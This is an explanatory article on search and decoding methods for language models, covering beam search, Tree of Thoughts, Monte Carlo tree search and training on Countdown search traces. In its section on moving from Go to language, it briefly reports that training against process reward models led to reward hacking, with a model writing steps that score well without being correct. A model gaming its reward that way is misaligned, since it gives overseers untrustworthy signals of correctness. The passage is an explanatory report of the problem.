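# Learned search and hand-designed decoding in language models: generalisation and control

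## What searching over a language model's outputs involves

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Those probabilities have to be turned into an answer, and finding a good one is a search problem because there are far more possible answers than any computer could generate and compare. In hand-designed search, engineers write code that calls the model and keeps the more promising attempts. They can also train the model to try an idea, abandon it, go back and try another within the text it generates, which is called learned search. Many working systems combine the two. They differ in how well they work on unfamiliar problems and in how far a person can inspect and restrict them, and a fair comparison has to account for how much computation each one uses.

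### Text generation as a tree

Models handle text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of one. Given a prompt x, the probability of an answer y with T tokens is a product, in which each token's probability depends on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The possible outputs of a language model form a tree with the prompt at its root. Each possible first token is a branch, and each possible next token branches off from there. Each node is a partial text, and each leaf is a finished answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, treat every method of generating text as a way of allocating computation across this tree. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, so no method explores more than a tiny fraction of the tree.

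A decoding rule is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text. The simplest is greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable token until the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length cap. It takes little compute, but it can miss the most probable text, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If the best continuation of A has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9, greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.18, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial texts at once.

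The most probable text may not be correct, so searching harder for it can reduce accuracy. On competition mathematics, Hariri and colleagues sampled up to 80 responses per problem from an open-weight reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Accuracy fell from 75.56% with a single response to 65.83% with 80 to choose from.

### Countdown

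Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines a few whole numbers to reach a target, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and using each number exactly once. For example, given {1, 4, 6, 8} and a target of 10, two solutions are (8 − 6) × (4 + 1) and 8 + 6 − (4 × 1). The Game of 24 is the same puzzle with four numbers and the target fixed at 24. Researchers like these games because solutions take exploration to find but are trivial to check, which is why Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) used Countdown in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*.

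Each move combines two of the remaining numbers using one of four operations and replaces the pair with the result. Four numbers form six pairs, so there are 24 possible first moves. The three numbers left form three pairs, which gives 12 second moves, and the last two numbers allow 4. There are therefore 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths from the start to a final number. Starting with five numbers adds an earlier move with 40 options (ten pairs, four operations), which raises the total to 46,080 paths.

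These figures treat 8 − 6 and 6 − 8 as one move. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts them separately and gets 48, 24 and 8 choices, which multiply to 9,216 paths for the same game. Both counts include duplicates, because computing 8 − 6 before 4 + 1 counts as a different path from computing it after, even though the resulting formula is the same.

Here is a short search with one dead end:

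- Start with 1, 4, 6, 8.
- Try 8 − 6 = 2, leaving 1, 2, 4.
- Try 4 − 2 = 2, leaving 1, 2. The four operations give 3, 1, 2 and 2. None is 10, so this is a dead end.
- Go back to 1, 2, 4.
- Try 4 + 1 = 5, leaving 2, 5.
- Try 2 × 5 = 10. Solved.

A written record of this kind is a search trace. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on similar traces, including their dead ends. Because every number must be used, a move can reach the target without solving the puzzle. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of {2, 3, 5} with target 10. Starting with 2 × 5 makes 10 immediately but leaves the 3 unused, so the search must backtrack before it finds 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10.

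### The four parts of a search

A search over a language model's outputs has to propose next steps, score the resulting partial solutions, choose which one to extend, and stop. The part that scores is called the evaluator, and the part that chooses is called the controller. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) treats choosing and stopping as the essential parts of search. On its account, a multi-step computation is a search when its next step and its stopping point both depend on what it has found so far. By that standard, greedy decoding is a borderline case, because it moves through the tree of possible outputs but never reconsiders a branch.

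| | Greedy decoding | Tree search run by a program | Reasoning model that backtracks in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Learned next-token probabilities | Learned, in a step format that people wrote | Learned |
| Scoring | The same probabilities | A model's ratings, under a prompt that people wrote | Learned, and often left unwritten |
| Choosing | Hand-written: top token, no going back | Hand-written: for instance, keep the best five | Learned |
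| Stopping | Hand-written: end token or length cap | Hand-written: for instance, after three steps | Learned, under a hand-written cap |

The middle column follows *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which a program controls how GPT-4 searches for solutions to the Game of 24. The researchers made each step one equation, because a step has to be small enough for the model to offer varied candidates and big enough to judge. The program prompts the model for possible next equations, then has it rate each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24. It keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process for three rounds. This is external search because the model proposes and rates steps, with no extra training, but does not change the program that runs the search. Search was worth trying because about 60% of ordinary step-by-step answers had already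 gone wrong after the first equation, and a method that never goes back cannot correct that mistake.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an example of in-context search. Its developers trained an existing base model with reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely), using a template that asked for reasoning first and then an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model increasingly reflected on its work and explored alternatives during training, and that its use of the word "wait" jumped at one point. No hand-written code determines when such a model backtracks, and its failed attempts remain in the text it conditions on.

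Nwadike and colleagues give an architectural reason for writing the attempts down. A single pass through a transformer, the usual kind of language model, does a fixed depth of computation, whereas a search may need any number of steps before it halts. Each written step allows another pass, which can use the earlier results.

Models can reach the same answer through different kinds of search, so the answer alone is little evidence of which kind took place. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three models the Game of 24 puzzle {3, 11, 11, 12}, and all three produced (3 − 11 ÷ 11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached this solution directly and didn't check it. Grok 3 Mini Beta also reached it directly, but then checked it. DeepSeek-R1 tried several routes and backtracked between them. To recover the search trees, the researchers had another language model read the text and label each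 move as calculation, verification or backtracking. The labels matched human annotation closely on this game (similarity above 0.9), but the trees are still reconstructions, whereas an external search program can log its nodes directly.

Even a learned search runs inside hand-written code, which can cut it short, for example by capping the number of tokens. When Hariri and colleagues ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on competition problems, 16% of its responses reached the cap of 81,920 tokens at high reasoning effort, and none did at low effort.

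Keeping the parts separate also lets researchers find out which one is failing. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, isolated the controller by having a program supply both the branches and noisy scores, so that the model only had to pick the next node. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did about as well as picking unvisited nodes at random, and its "thinking" mode did worse. Fine-tuning on search traces improved the model considerably. Li and Tao (2026) built *LiTS*, a software framework with interchangeable search components, and found that where the possible steps are unlimited, lack of variety in the model's proposals limited tree search more than scoring quality did.

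### Policy, value, verifier, pass@k and budget

A policy is a rule, usually a probabilistic one, for picking the next action given what has happened so far. In external search, the word normally means the model that proposes steps. In learned search, the same policy both proposes steps and chooses between them, because the model can also generate choices, such as "go back to 1, 2, 4", as text.

A value function estimates how well a given policy will do if it continues from a partial solution. Countdown is small enough to calculate this by hand. Suppose the policy picks every remaining move uniformly at random. After 8 − 6 = 2, with 1, 2 and 4 left, one of the 12 × 4 = 48 ways to finish reaches 10, so the value is 1/48. After 8 + 6 = 14, with 1, 4 and 14 left, six of the 48 do, so the value is 1/8. A search guided by these values would try the 8 + 6 branch first. Interpreting a value requires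 knowing which policy it assumes, since both positions would have a value of 1 under a policy that never makes a mistake.

A verifier checks finished answers. For Countdown, a few lines of code can do this without error. For an essay or an informal proof, the verifier may be a trained model that makes mistakes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that the word "reward" tends to blur two uses of scores from a verifier or a value function. Search uses the scores to guide work on one problem and leaves the model unchanged, while reinforcement learning uses them to update the model's parameters, which changes its behaviour on every later problem.

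Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system with an exact verifier can return a correct answer whenever it samples one, so its accuracy equals pass@k. Without an exact verifier, its accuracy can be much lower. The Qwen model that Hariri and colleagues tested reached a pass@80 of 91.67%, but the most common of the 80 answers was correct only 78.33% of the time.

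The search budget is the amount a search may use on one problem, measured in tokens, model calls or another declared unit. It includes abandoned branches and calls to the evaluator. Ten samples with a compute-intensive evaluator can easily use more compute than twenty samples without one.

### Reliability, generalisation and control

Reliability is how steadily a system performs, which average accuracy does not measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and a limit on the harm a failure does. Its consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². A system that always solves the same half of its tasks scores 1, and a system that solves every task half the time scores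 0, although both have 50% accuracy. Across 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

Search makes it easy to overlook the gap between solving a problem once and solving it reliably, because an erratic system can score well on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right. Across the 20 model configurations that Hariri and colleagues ran on 120 competition problems, the median pass@80 was 82.08%, but the median share of problems on which all 80 answers were right was 15.00%. A reliable search for Countdown would solve the same puzzles on every run, regardless of the order of the numbers, and would report failure when it found no solution instead of giving a wrong one.

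Generalisation covers four different things, and a search can manage one without the others.

- New instances: puzzles of the same size that were not in training. Gandhi and colleagues held out both new sets of input numbers and new targets.
- Larger problems: five numbers instead of four, or a deeper tree.
- Larger budgets: continued improvement when the model spends more on a problem than it did in training, which goes by the name of compute extrapolation.
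- New kinds of task: from number puzzles to proofs, say.

The effects of problem size and a limited budget are easy to confuse. Gandhi and colleagues used problems with four numbers partly because written searches over five can run to 60,000 tokens, and their model had room for only 4,096. A learned search that fails on five numbers may therefore have run out of space. Hand-written code also needs a larger budget for larger problems. The program that handles four numbers will run on five unchanged, but it must search 40 times as many paths. A new kind of task may also need new step formats and prompts.

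Control over a search means being able to read it, limit it, and guarantee something about it. Hand-written code often offers stronger guarantees. A program that tries all 1,152 paths will either find a solution or prove that there is none. But that guarantee depends on the search being exhaustive, and most practical programs prune. The depth-first program that Qin and colleagues used discards a state if the sum of its numbers differs from the target by more than the target's own value. It solved 57% of 500,000 puzzles, and it sometimes failed because it pruned the correct path early. Pruning is safe only when the check proves that no completion can succeed, and a model's rating of "impossible" doesn't prove that. A program that relies on a model for proposals also explores only the steps the model proposes. In both hand-designed and learned search, an exact verifier at the end ensures that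 no wrong Countdown answer is returned, but it can't ensure that the search finds a right one.

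## Running a search procedure written by hand

Anyone who sets up a hand-designed search has to decide in advance what the code should look for and how much compute it may use. The table lists the usual choices and how much compute each uses relative to a single greedy answer.

| Procedure | What it looks for | Cost | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | The likeliest next token, every time | One answer | Length cap |
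| Sampling | Nothing; it draws at random | One answer | Temperature, nucleus threshold |
| Beam search | A likely whole text | About n answers, for n texts kept | n, length correction |
| Best-of-n | The answer an evaluator scores highest | n answers and n evaluations | n, choice of evaluator |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | n answers | n |
| Tree of Thoughts | Partial solutions that a model rates well | Proposals and ratings at every step | Step size, number kept, prompts |
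| Monte Carlo tree search | Branches with a high average score | A proposal and an evaluation per simulation | Simulations, exploration constant, evaluator |

### Choosing one token at a time

Greedy decoding has few settings besides the length cap, though code can also block tokens that would break a required format. It produces only one attempt per prompt, so any method that needs several different attempts has to sample.

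Temperature controls how varied the samples are. If the model gives a token probability p, sampling at temperature T draws that token with probability proportional to p^(1/T). For three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy choice.

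Nucleus sampling ranks all tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the third token in the example drops out and the other two get 0.67 and 0.33. Cutting off the unlikely tokens is useful because a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them, so there is a fair chance of sampling one even though each is very unlikely, and a single absurd token stays in the context for the rest of the answer. The group may be a single token when one token has most of the probability, and can grow to hundreds when many continuations are plausible.

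Yao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in Tree of Thoughts, and Wei and colleagues list 0.6 to 0.8 as typical for tree search over code. Temperature acts on each token separately, so lowering it differs from power sampling, a method that aims to favour answers that are likely as a whole.

### Beam search and the trouble with the most probable text

At each step, beam search extends each of the n partial texts it has kept by every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps the n most probable results. In the earlier example, where greedy decoding ended with a text of probability 0.18, a beam of two would have kept both first tokens and found the text of probability 0.36.

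Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute the single most probable text in machine translation. Beam search had long looked like a fast approximation to that text, which nobody could compute exactly. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a partial text that is already less probable than some finished text can never lead to a more probable one. Discarding all such partial texts made exact search feasible, if slow, on the 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set.

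The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with n = 10 scored higher, at 30.3, because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a good translation can be less probable than an empty one. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, counting the end marker, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. This is more likely with longer sentences, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens the empty translation was almost always the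 most probable.

Correcting for length makes exact search much better, but not better than beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne divided each log-probability by the length of the text, on the roughly half of the test set where exact search remained practical. This raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4, while plain beam search with n = 10 scored 37.0. Exact search also scored 37.0 when they forced it to match the length of the beam's output, so most of the loss came from length. A larger translation model preferred the empty output for only 25.8% of sentences, and neither figure should be assumed to hold for current models. Short outputs don't fully explain the mismatch between probable and good, though, because the fall in accuracy that Hariri and colleagues saw when they kept the likeliest of 80 reasoning responses came after averaging over length.

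Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, turned the problem around and asked which objective beam search solves exactly. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high for unexpected tokens. For a beam of one, which is greedy choice, the objective is to maximise

log p(y | x) − λ × Σₜ (uₜ − uₜ*)²

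where uₜ is the surprisal of the token chosen at step t, uₜ* is the lowest surprisal available at that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ grows without limit, the solution becomes exactly the greedy one. A similar formula over sets of texts gives beam search.

In the example above, the good translation has a total surprisal of 7.13 (using natural logarithms) and the empty one 6.91, so the empty one scores better when λ = 0. But all of the empty translation's surprisal comes from one step, where the most likely token had a surprisal of 0.36. Its penalty is therefore (6.91 − 0.36)², or about 43. If each token of the good translation was the most likely at its step, its penalty is zero, and a λ of 0.01 is enough to make the good translation score better.

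Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. People tend to find "the family that you cook for" easier than "the family you cook for" because "that" signals the clause before its content arrives. In their translation experiments, more evenly spread surprisal went with higher BLEU, and exact search with an explicit penalty for uneven surprisal performed about as well as beam search. Beam search was adopted to save computation, but it also favours a style that spreads information evenly, and this preference is a large part of why it works. The preference also explains why a bigger beam can reduce quality. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows BLEU on English–German peaking at a beam size of 10, before the outputs become too short.

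An alternative is to search for what the user wants. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) compares many decoding algorithms under several quality measures and finds that the best algorithm depends heavily on the measure.

### Best-of-n and majority vote

Best-of-n is the simplest way to search for answers using a criterion other than probability. The model samples n complete answers, an evaluator scores them, and the code returns the one with the highest score. The samples are independent, so the model can generate them in parallel. The weak point is the evaluator. A larger n raises the chance that the samples include a correct answer, but also the chance that they include a wrong one that the evaluator scores too highly.

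Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, samples n chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer, so it needs no evaluator. It estimates the model's most probable answer by counting together all the different texts that lead to it, whereas beam search looks for one probable text. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of samples and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a vote over many samples will nearly always be right. If one wrong answer appears in 50% of samples, voting makes the system reliably wrong. The method applies only where separate samples can give the same answer, so it suits problems with numerical answers but not essay writing.

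*DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 79.8% to 86.7%. Its pass@64 was 90.0%, so voting achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with a perfect verifier. GPT-4o, a model without trained long reasoning, improved only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 votes. Repeated sampling can't do much when the model rarely produces a right answer.

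### Tree of Thoughts

Best-of-n uses as much compute on an answer that went wrong in its first line as on one that is nearly finished. Tree of Thoughts scores partial solutions so the program can drop bad ones early. The user decides how large a step is, how the model produces candidate steps, how it evaluates them, and in what order the program explores them.

For short steps, such as one equation, Yao and colleagues asked the model for several candidates in one prompt, which avoids duplicates. For long steps, such as a plan for a passage of text, they sampled each candidate separately, since long samples differ anyway. The evaluator can rate each partial solution or vote between several. The search can be breadth-first, which carries the best b candidates forward from each level, or depth-first, which follows the most promising line until the evaluator rejects it and then backs up.

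The Game of 24 test set was 100 fairly hard puzzles. GPT-4 solved 4% of them with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 9% with a majority vote over 100 samples, and 74% with Tree of Thoughts keeping five candidates per level (b = 5). Keeping only one candidate per level still solved 45%. Taking 100 step-by-step samples and checking the answers perfectly solved 49%, which is the most telling comparison. Tree of Thoughts generated fewer tokens per puzzle than those 100 samples (5,500 against 6,700), but its reported cost was higher ($0.74 against $0.47). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search uses about 70 nodes per puzzle with four model calls each, or about 280 calls.

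Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time, either proposing steps or rating them. The success rate was 64% when GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's proposals and 31% when GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's proposals. On this game, good proposals mattered more than good ratings.

The program filled in five-by-five crosswords depth-first and backed up whenever GPT-4 judged a remaining clue impossible. It got 60% of words right and solved 20% of the puzzles (4 of 20), while step-by-step reasoning got 15.6% of words right and solved 1% of puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words because they were rare or obsolete, such as "agend", which it treated as a typo for "agenda". With the pruning turned off, the search reached the full solution of three puzzles that the pruned search could not solve within its 100 steps. But it got only 41.5% of words right overall, so pruning helped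 on the whole despite GPT-4's mistakes.

The gains were small on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy went from 86% to 90%.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Breadth-first search with a fixed b never returns to a candidate it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch available and decides again, at each round, where to spend the next bit of effort. One round, called a simulation, has four stages:

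1. Selection: starting from the root, the program moves to the child with the highest score, and repeats this until it reaches a node that it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion: the model proposes next steps from there. Each gets a prior, the probability that the model assigns to it.
3. Evaluation: a value model scores the new position, or the language model completes the solution and a verifier checks it.
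4. Backup: the program adds the result to the average value of every node along the path, and adds one to their visit counts.

The selection score in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and in many systems modelled on it, is

score = value + c × prior × √(parent visits) / (1 + child visits)

The value is high for branches that have done well so far. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for steps to which the model assigns high probability and which the search has rarely tried. The user sets c, the exploration constant.

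In this example, c = 1 and the parent has 12 visits. Branch A has value 0.5, prior 0.6 and 10 visits. Branch B has value 0.4, prior 0.3 and 2 visits.

- A: 0.5 + 0.6 × 3.46 / 11 = 0.69
- B: 0.4 + 0.3 × 3.46 / 3 = 0.75

The search goes to B, although A has a better record and a better prior, because B's two visits are weak evidence. If the evaluation comes back at 0.1, B's average falls to 0.3 over three visits, its score falls to 0.57, and the next simulation goes to A. If it comes back at 0.7, B scores 0.77 and gets another visit. With c = 0.5, the original scores would have been 0.59 for A and 0.57 for B, and the search would have stayed with A.

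Wei and colleagues give typical settings for mathematics as c between 1 and 4, with 16 to 128 simulations and a depth of 8 to 20 steps. The user also chooses what the backup stage records. Averages suit noisy scores, but recording the best result below each node makes more sense when the scores come from an exact check such as a unit test, because the user needs only one working program.

### Why it has been hard to move from Go to language

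*DeepSeek-R1* reports a failed attempt to repeat AlphaGo's training loop, in which search produces better moves, the networks train on them, and the improved networks make the next search stronger. Text branches far more than a board game does, and when the developers capped the number of extensions per node, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model precise enough to guide each step, and without one the loop didn't keep producing improvements. They still thought Monte Carlo tree search could help at answer time with an already trained value model, and they add that their failures don't show the approach to be unworkable.

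Process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, caused similar trouble. It was hard to define what counts as one step and to tell whether a step was correct. Training against such a model also led to reward hacking, where the language model learns to write steps that score well without being right.

Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, explained in a May 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel why this kind of search suits Go better than open-ended reasoning. A Go position has at most 361 legal moves, and a finished game has a definite winner, so a network can learn to judge unfinished positions well enough that the search needn't play them out. Open-ended reasoning has neither advantage. Jang also pointed out that a language model will almost never produce the same next thought twice, so nearly every child has been visited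 once or not at all. If all the children of a node have one visit, the fraction in the selection formula is the same for each, and the rule ranks them only by value and prior, without the correction for neglected branches that is the point of the method. Jang suggested that the rule may also be too greedy, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't lead to a solution. He expects forward search to return in some form, perhaps first in mathematics, where it is easier to see which paths are going well.

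*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault. In one search tree from the experiments, the program had explored a derivation by substitution eight times. A second branch held the same derivation in different words, and a third used a different idea. The second and third branches had one visit each, so the standard rule treated them as equally unexplored. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that if every inferior strategy comes in m wordings, counting visits separately for each wording wastes about m times as much effort on inferior strategies as counting them together. The proposed remedy, a learned estimate of how familiar a branch is, improved results on mathematics and search tasks.

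### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Even a perfect selection rule can choose badly if the scores are inaccurate. Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* They had a 13-billion-parameter code model write database queries and short programs to solve word problems, and compared tree search with re-ranking, which is best-of-n with five samples. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they started with an evaluator that had access to the correct result and inverted its score at random. Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, and began to do better at around 90%.

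Tree search is more sensitive to evaluator errors than re-ranking because it uses the evaluator at every step, while re-ranking uses it only on finished programs. If a solution takes five steps and any wrong choice is fatal, an evaluator that chooses correctly 90% of the time gets all five steps right 59% of the time, and one that chooses correctly 80% of the time does so 33% of the time.

Real evaluators were mostly not accurate enough. Given one correct and one incorrect database query, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time. Running the queries and showing the evaluator the results raised that rate from 67% to 90% for GPT-3.5 on the easier of two query sets. Yet on that set, re-ranking reached 70.3% and tree search 67.5% with the best of these improved evaluators. With a perfect evaluator, tree search reached 76.2% and re-ranking 71.0%. Tree search was also slower,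 taking 266 seconds per query on the harder set with the same improved evaluator, compared with 16 for re-ranking.

The 90% threshold may not hold for other models or search procedures. The models date from 2023, and evaluators have improved since. Chen and colleagues' tree search also always extended the highest-scoring partial program, with no bonus for neglected branches, so it was less likely to recover from a bad score than a search using the formula above. When a wrong partial program scored well, the search kept extending it and explored few alternatives.

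### Where tree search pays

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best when a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics with numerical answers and code with unit tests. Studies in these areas routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding. This comparison favours tree search, because greedy decoding produces one answer while tree search may use enough compute for a hundred. A comparison with best-of-n using the same compute would be more informative. For open-ended writing, which has no such check, they find little gain over good ordinary decoding. They also advise against tree search on easy problems and where checking uses so much compute that little remains for exploring. In those cases, re-ranking or a small majority vote is often better.

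The survey favours Tree of Thoughts over Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) when answers have to come quickly or the model's ratings are reliable. MCTS has the advantage on long problems where intermediate steps look misleadingly good or bad, because it revises its estimates as results come in. Using 20–30% of the compute for evaluation worked well across the studies surveyed.

A reliable check doesn't guarantee that more search helps. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues ran AlphaGo-style search on GSM8K and the Game of 24, and accuracy fell as the search budget grew. They then replaced the selection formula with two older techniques. The first draws a varied set of candidate steps from the model's distribution. The second, sequential halving, gives every candidate an equal share of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats. For example, with eight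 candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each, and the last two get four each. With these changes, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with the budget. The model and the task were the same, so at least part of the earlier decline came from how the search had allocated its simulations.

*Wider or Deeper?* (2025) attributes the problem to a different setting, the fixed number of children per node. Best-of-n benefits from drawing many different answers, and a tree that allows only a few children at each node loses this benefit. The paper's proposed method, adaptive branching MCTS, chooses at each node between generating a new candidate and developing an existing one.

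## Training a model to imitate a search procedure

A hand-designed search program can also generate training data. Developers log its steps on many problems, including dead ends, and train a language model to write similar logs. The trained model then does the whole search in one stream of text, without the program, so this is the most direct way to produce a learned search.

### From program runs to training text

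The recipe is short:

1. Choose one or more solvers, meaning programs that can already search the problem.
2. Run them on many problems and record every move.
3. Write each record as text in the order it happened, with the dead ends and the returns to earlier states left in.
4. Train a model to predict each next token of these texts.
5. Give the model a new problem, sample a trace, and check whether it contains a correct solution.

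Most of the decisions are in step 3. Here is the search for 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8 again, in a trimmed version of the format Gandhi and colleagues used for Stream of Search. This version shows only one of the four attempts at the dead end.

```
Current State: 10:[1, 4, 6, 8]
Exploring Operation: 8-6=2, Resulting Numbers: [1, 4, 2]
Generated Node #0,0
Moving to Node #0,0
Exploring Operation: 4-2=2, Resulting Numbers: [1, 2]
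Generated Node #0,0,0
Moving to Node #0,0,0
Exploring Operation: 1+2=3, Resulting Numbers: [3]
3,10 unequal: No Solution
Moving to Node #0,0
Exploring Operation: 4+1=5, Resulting Numbers: [2, 5]
Generated Node #0,0,1
Moving to Node #0,0,1
Exploring Operation: 2*5=10, Resulting Numbers: [10]
10,10 equal: Goal Reached
```

Each node number gives the node's position in the tree, so #0,0,1 is the second child of the root's first child. The search backtracks at the line that returns to #0,0 after the failure.

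Training minimises −Σₜ log p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), where x is the puzzle and z is the search trace. This loss weights every token equally, so the model is trained to reproduce incorrect steps as much as correct ones. Runs that never found a solution can also be used as training examples.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote the current state, the goal, the order of exploration, the backtracking and the goal checks into the traces, but left out the solvers' scores for each state and the pruning rule. A reader can therefore see that the search went to one node before another, but not why. Gandhi and colleagues reasoned that a model has to form its own version of anything the text leaves out, and that later training can improve that version, whereas the model learns to write out any operation that the text includes. The argument is plausible, but they left traces that include the scores to future work.

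The layout of the training text can determine whether a model learns the search. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, trained small transformers to list the nodes of a tree in breadth-first or depth-first order. Breadth-first order was easy, because the text contained a queue and the next node followed from its latest entry. Depth-first order was harder, because the model has to establish that it has visited all k children before it returns to a parent, and the evidence is scattered over the earlier text. If the model retrieves each item correctly with probability r, it retrieves all k correctly with probability r^k, and measured accuracy fell in roughly this way as k grew. With r = 0.99, that would be 96% for 4 children and 53% for 64. Listing the visited children next to each decision made depth-first order as easy to learn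 as breadth-first.

### Stream of Search

Stream of Search used 12 simple solvers. Ten ran breadth-first search, each keeping the best one, two, three, four or five children of each state under one of two scores. The other two ran depth-first search, one with each score. The sum score is the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers, and the factor score is the distance between that sum and the nearest factor of the target. With 1, 2 and 4 left and a target of 10, the sum is 7, so the sum score is 3 and the factor score is 2 (the nearest factor is 5).

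Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on traces of 500,000 search runs, of which only 285,501, or 57.1%, reached the target. They trained an identical model for the same number of steps on correct solutions without any search, one for each of the 500,000 puzzles. On new sets of input numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.27% of puzzles and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%. When the targets were new as well, the model trained on traces solved slightly fewer, 49.00%.

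The model trained on traces had far fewer correct solutions in its training data, so their number can't explain its lead. Extra computation might explain it, since the model visited about 75 states on average in the puzzles it solved, while the other model wrote out a single three-move solution. Qin and colleagues later compared the two kinds of training at equal compute.

On average, the model did slightly worse than its solvers, which remain the better choice for anyone who only wants Countdown answers. But the solvers use code that does the arithmetic perfectly and tracks the remaining numbers, while the model has to do both itself. It made about 2.2 arithmetic errors per trace. It rarely got the structure of the search wrong, with fewer than one trace in a hundred jumping to a node that had no parent. Some of the shortfall may therefore have come from arithmetic rather than search.

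To find out whether the model had copied one particular solver, the researchers compared the states it visited with those visited by each solver. The overlap between two traces is the number of states they share, divided by the number of states in the longer trace. If one trace visits 40 states, another visits 60, and 24 appear in both, the overlap is 24/60 = 0.4. The model's average overlap across puzzles was highest with depth-first search using the sum score, at 0.57, and lowest with breadth-first search keeping five children and using the same score, at 0.27.

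Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't mainly use any one strategy from its training data. That seems right, but it isn't evidence of a new strategy, because a model that picked one of the 12 solvers at random for each puzzle and copied it perfectly would also overlap only partly with each solver. The better evidence of new behaviour comes from the same model after reinforcement learning.

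### Searchformer

A\* is a classical algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each candidate state n, it adds the length of the path from the start, c(n), to an estimate of the remaining distance, h(n), and expands the state with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A\* returns a shortest path.

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on traces of A\* solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto docks, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each line of a trace either creates a candidate or closes it, meaning that A\* has picked it for expansion. In a maze, the line "close 0 1 c1 c2" records that the search picked the square at (0, 1), one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal. Unlike in Stream of Search, the text includes the scores that guide the search. The finished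 plan comes after the trace.

Models can imitate a search procedure exactly. When A\* broke ties by a fixed rule, so that each maze had only one correct trace, the models reproduced the entire trace, thousands of tokens long, for more than 90% of test mazes.

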